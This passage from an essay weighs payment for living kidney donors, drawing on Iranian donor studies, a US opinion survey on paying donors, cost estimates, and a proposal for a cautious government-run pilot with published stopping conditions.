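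The donors' own accounts are less clear. *A fair exchange*, which argues for paying donors in England without copying Iran, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78 per cent were satisfied and 22 per cent regretted donating. In a study by the urologist Javaad Zargooshi, however, 76 per cent of sellers thought kidney sales should be banned. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* mentions reports that 60 per cent of paid donors had bad health afterwards. These studies may have reached different kinds of donor, and sellers who are ill or ashamed are probably the hardest to find. The empty waiting list can't settle the question because it counts only the patients, just as sugar output was a poor measure of emancipation because it left out how the freed people fared.

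### What Americans think about payment

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 US residents about legalising payment to kidney donors. Each respondent considered one system, in which either a public agency or the patient paid donors $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tax credits. Each respondent then chose between that system and the present one under five different assumptions about how many extra transplants it would produce.

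*Paying for kidneys* (American Economic Association, 2019) found that about 46 per cent of respondents supported paying kidney donors in every case and 21 per cent opposed it in every case. Another 18 per cent opposed it at first but switched if it would produce enough transplants. Support was much higher when a public agency paid than when patients did, but the amount paid made no difference. With a public agency paying, 64 per cent were in favour even if payment led to no extra transplants, and 77 per cent if it met the whole demand. With patients paying, the figures were 49 and 63 per cent.

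The respondents' main objection to payment by patients was unfairness to those who could not afford a kidney. A public agency can avoid this by buying kidneys and allocating them by medical need, so many people who dislike a kidney market may be objecting to something that paying donors does not require. The opponents' answers also reflected more than a wish to sound respectable. In a separate choice, where refusing could lose them money, only 21 per cent of those who always opposed payment let the researchers donate to a group that campaigns for it, compared with 43 per cent of other respondents.

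The survey pools opinions and can't show that the majority is right. The sample resembled the American population, so it contained few people who were likely to sell a kidney, and the respondents did not hear from anyone who had sold one.

### Forecasts and discussion

For the 18 per cent whose answer depended on the number of transplants, a good forecast could settle the question. *Eliminating financial disincentives to living kidney donation* cites an estimate by Philip Held and colleagues that paying every living donor $45,000 would cost the US government about $2.6 billion a year and save $14.1 billion on dialysis. Even a fifth of those savings would cover the cost. But this is a single estimate, so a legislator would do better to ask many surgeons, economists and kidney specialists for separate forecasts of how many people would donate, how many unpaid donors would drop out, and how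 healthy the paid donors would be ten years later.

Those forecasts might still share an error. *Kidneys for Sale* (Jackson, Haugen and Segev, 2022), a commentary on the Mashhad study, notes that most earlier research asked people about hypothetical payments. People's answers about money may not predict their behaviour. In *Factors Influencing Willingness to Pursue Living Kidney Donation Among Relatives of Patients* (2025), relatives often named cost as a deterrent, but naming it did not consistently predict whether they took steps towards donating. If every forecaster relies on surveys like these, adding more forecasters will help very little.

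Forecasts don't help with the 21 per cent who object to payment however many lives it would save. Some of them may think selling part of one's body is degrading even if the seller is content. Discussion suits this objection better, with participants making private judgments before and after, as in the procedure for solitary confinement. The groups should include patients, unpaid donors, people who sold a kidney in Iran, and people poor enough to find $45,000 hard to refuse. *Public Opinions on Removing Disincentives and Introducing Incentives for Organ Donation* describes patients who felt uneasy about benefiting from other people's poverty, but would consider paying a donor if their condition became more urgent. The same review found that more people accepted than rejected covering donors' costs or giving indirect rewards such as free lifelong health insurance, while very few accepted cash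 payments.

### A limited trial

Some steps to help living kidney donors need no trial. *Motivators and Barriers to Living Donor Kidney Transplant* (Zazoulina, Khehra and Gill, 2022) surveyed 138 past and potential donors in British Columbia, who most wanted help with family duties and money. In early December 2026 the PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease charity, welcomed the US Senate's unanimous vote for a bill to remove insurance and medical-leave barriers for living donors. Measures like these reduce the burdens of donating without paying anyone to do it, and a later Congress could easily repeal them.

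Payment itself is harder to undo, because a donor cannot get a kidney back even if Congress ends the programme. That is a reason to start small, but it favours the ban less than it seems to, because the deaths of patients waiting for a kidney are also irreversible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has supported a bill to authorise government-run pilot studies of incentives, on the grounds that people argue from ideology when they have no evidence.

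In a cautious pilot, a public agency would pay donors in some form other than cash and give the kidneys to patients by medical need. Donors would have several months to change their minds and would receive free medical care for life. The organisers would follow all of them for at least ten years, including those who withdrew before surgery. Before the first operation, the organisers should publish the conditions under which they would stop the pilot. They should stop if total donations fall. For example, if a region had 400 unpaid donors a year, and the pilot attracted 300 paid donors but left only 50 unpaid ones, patients would receive 50 fewer kidneys a year. They should also stop if paid donors have clearly worse health or more regret than similar unpaid donors, or if most donors say they agreed only because they were in debt, even if the waiting list is getting shorter.
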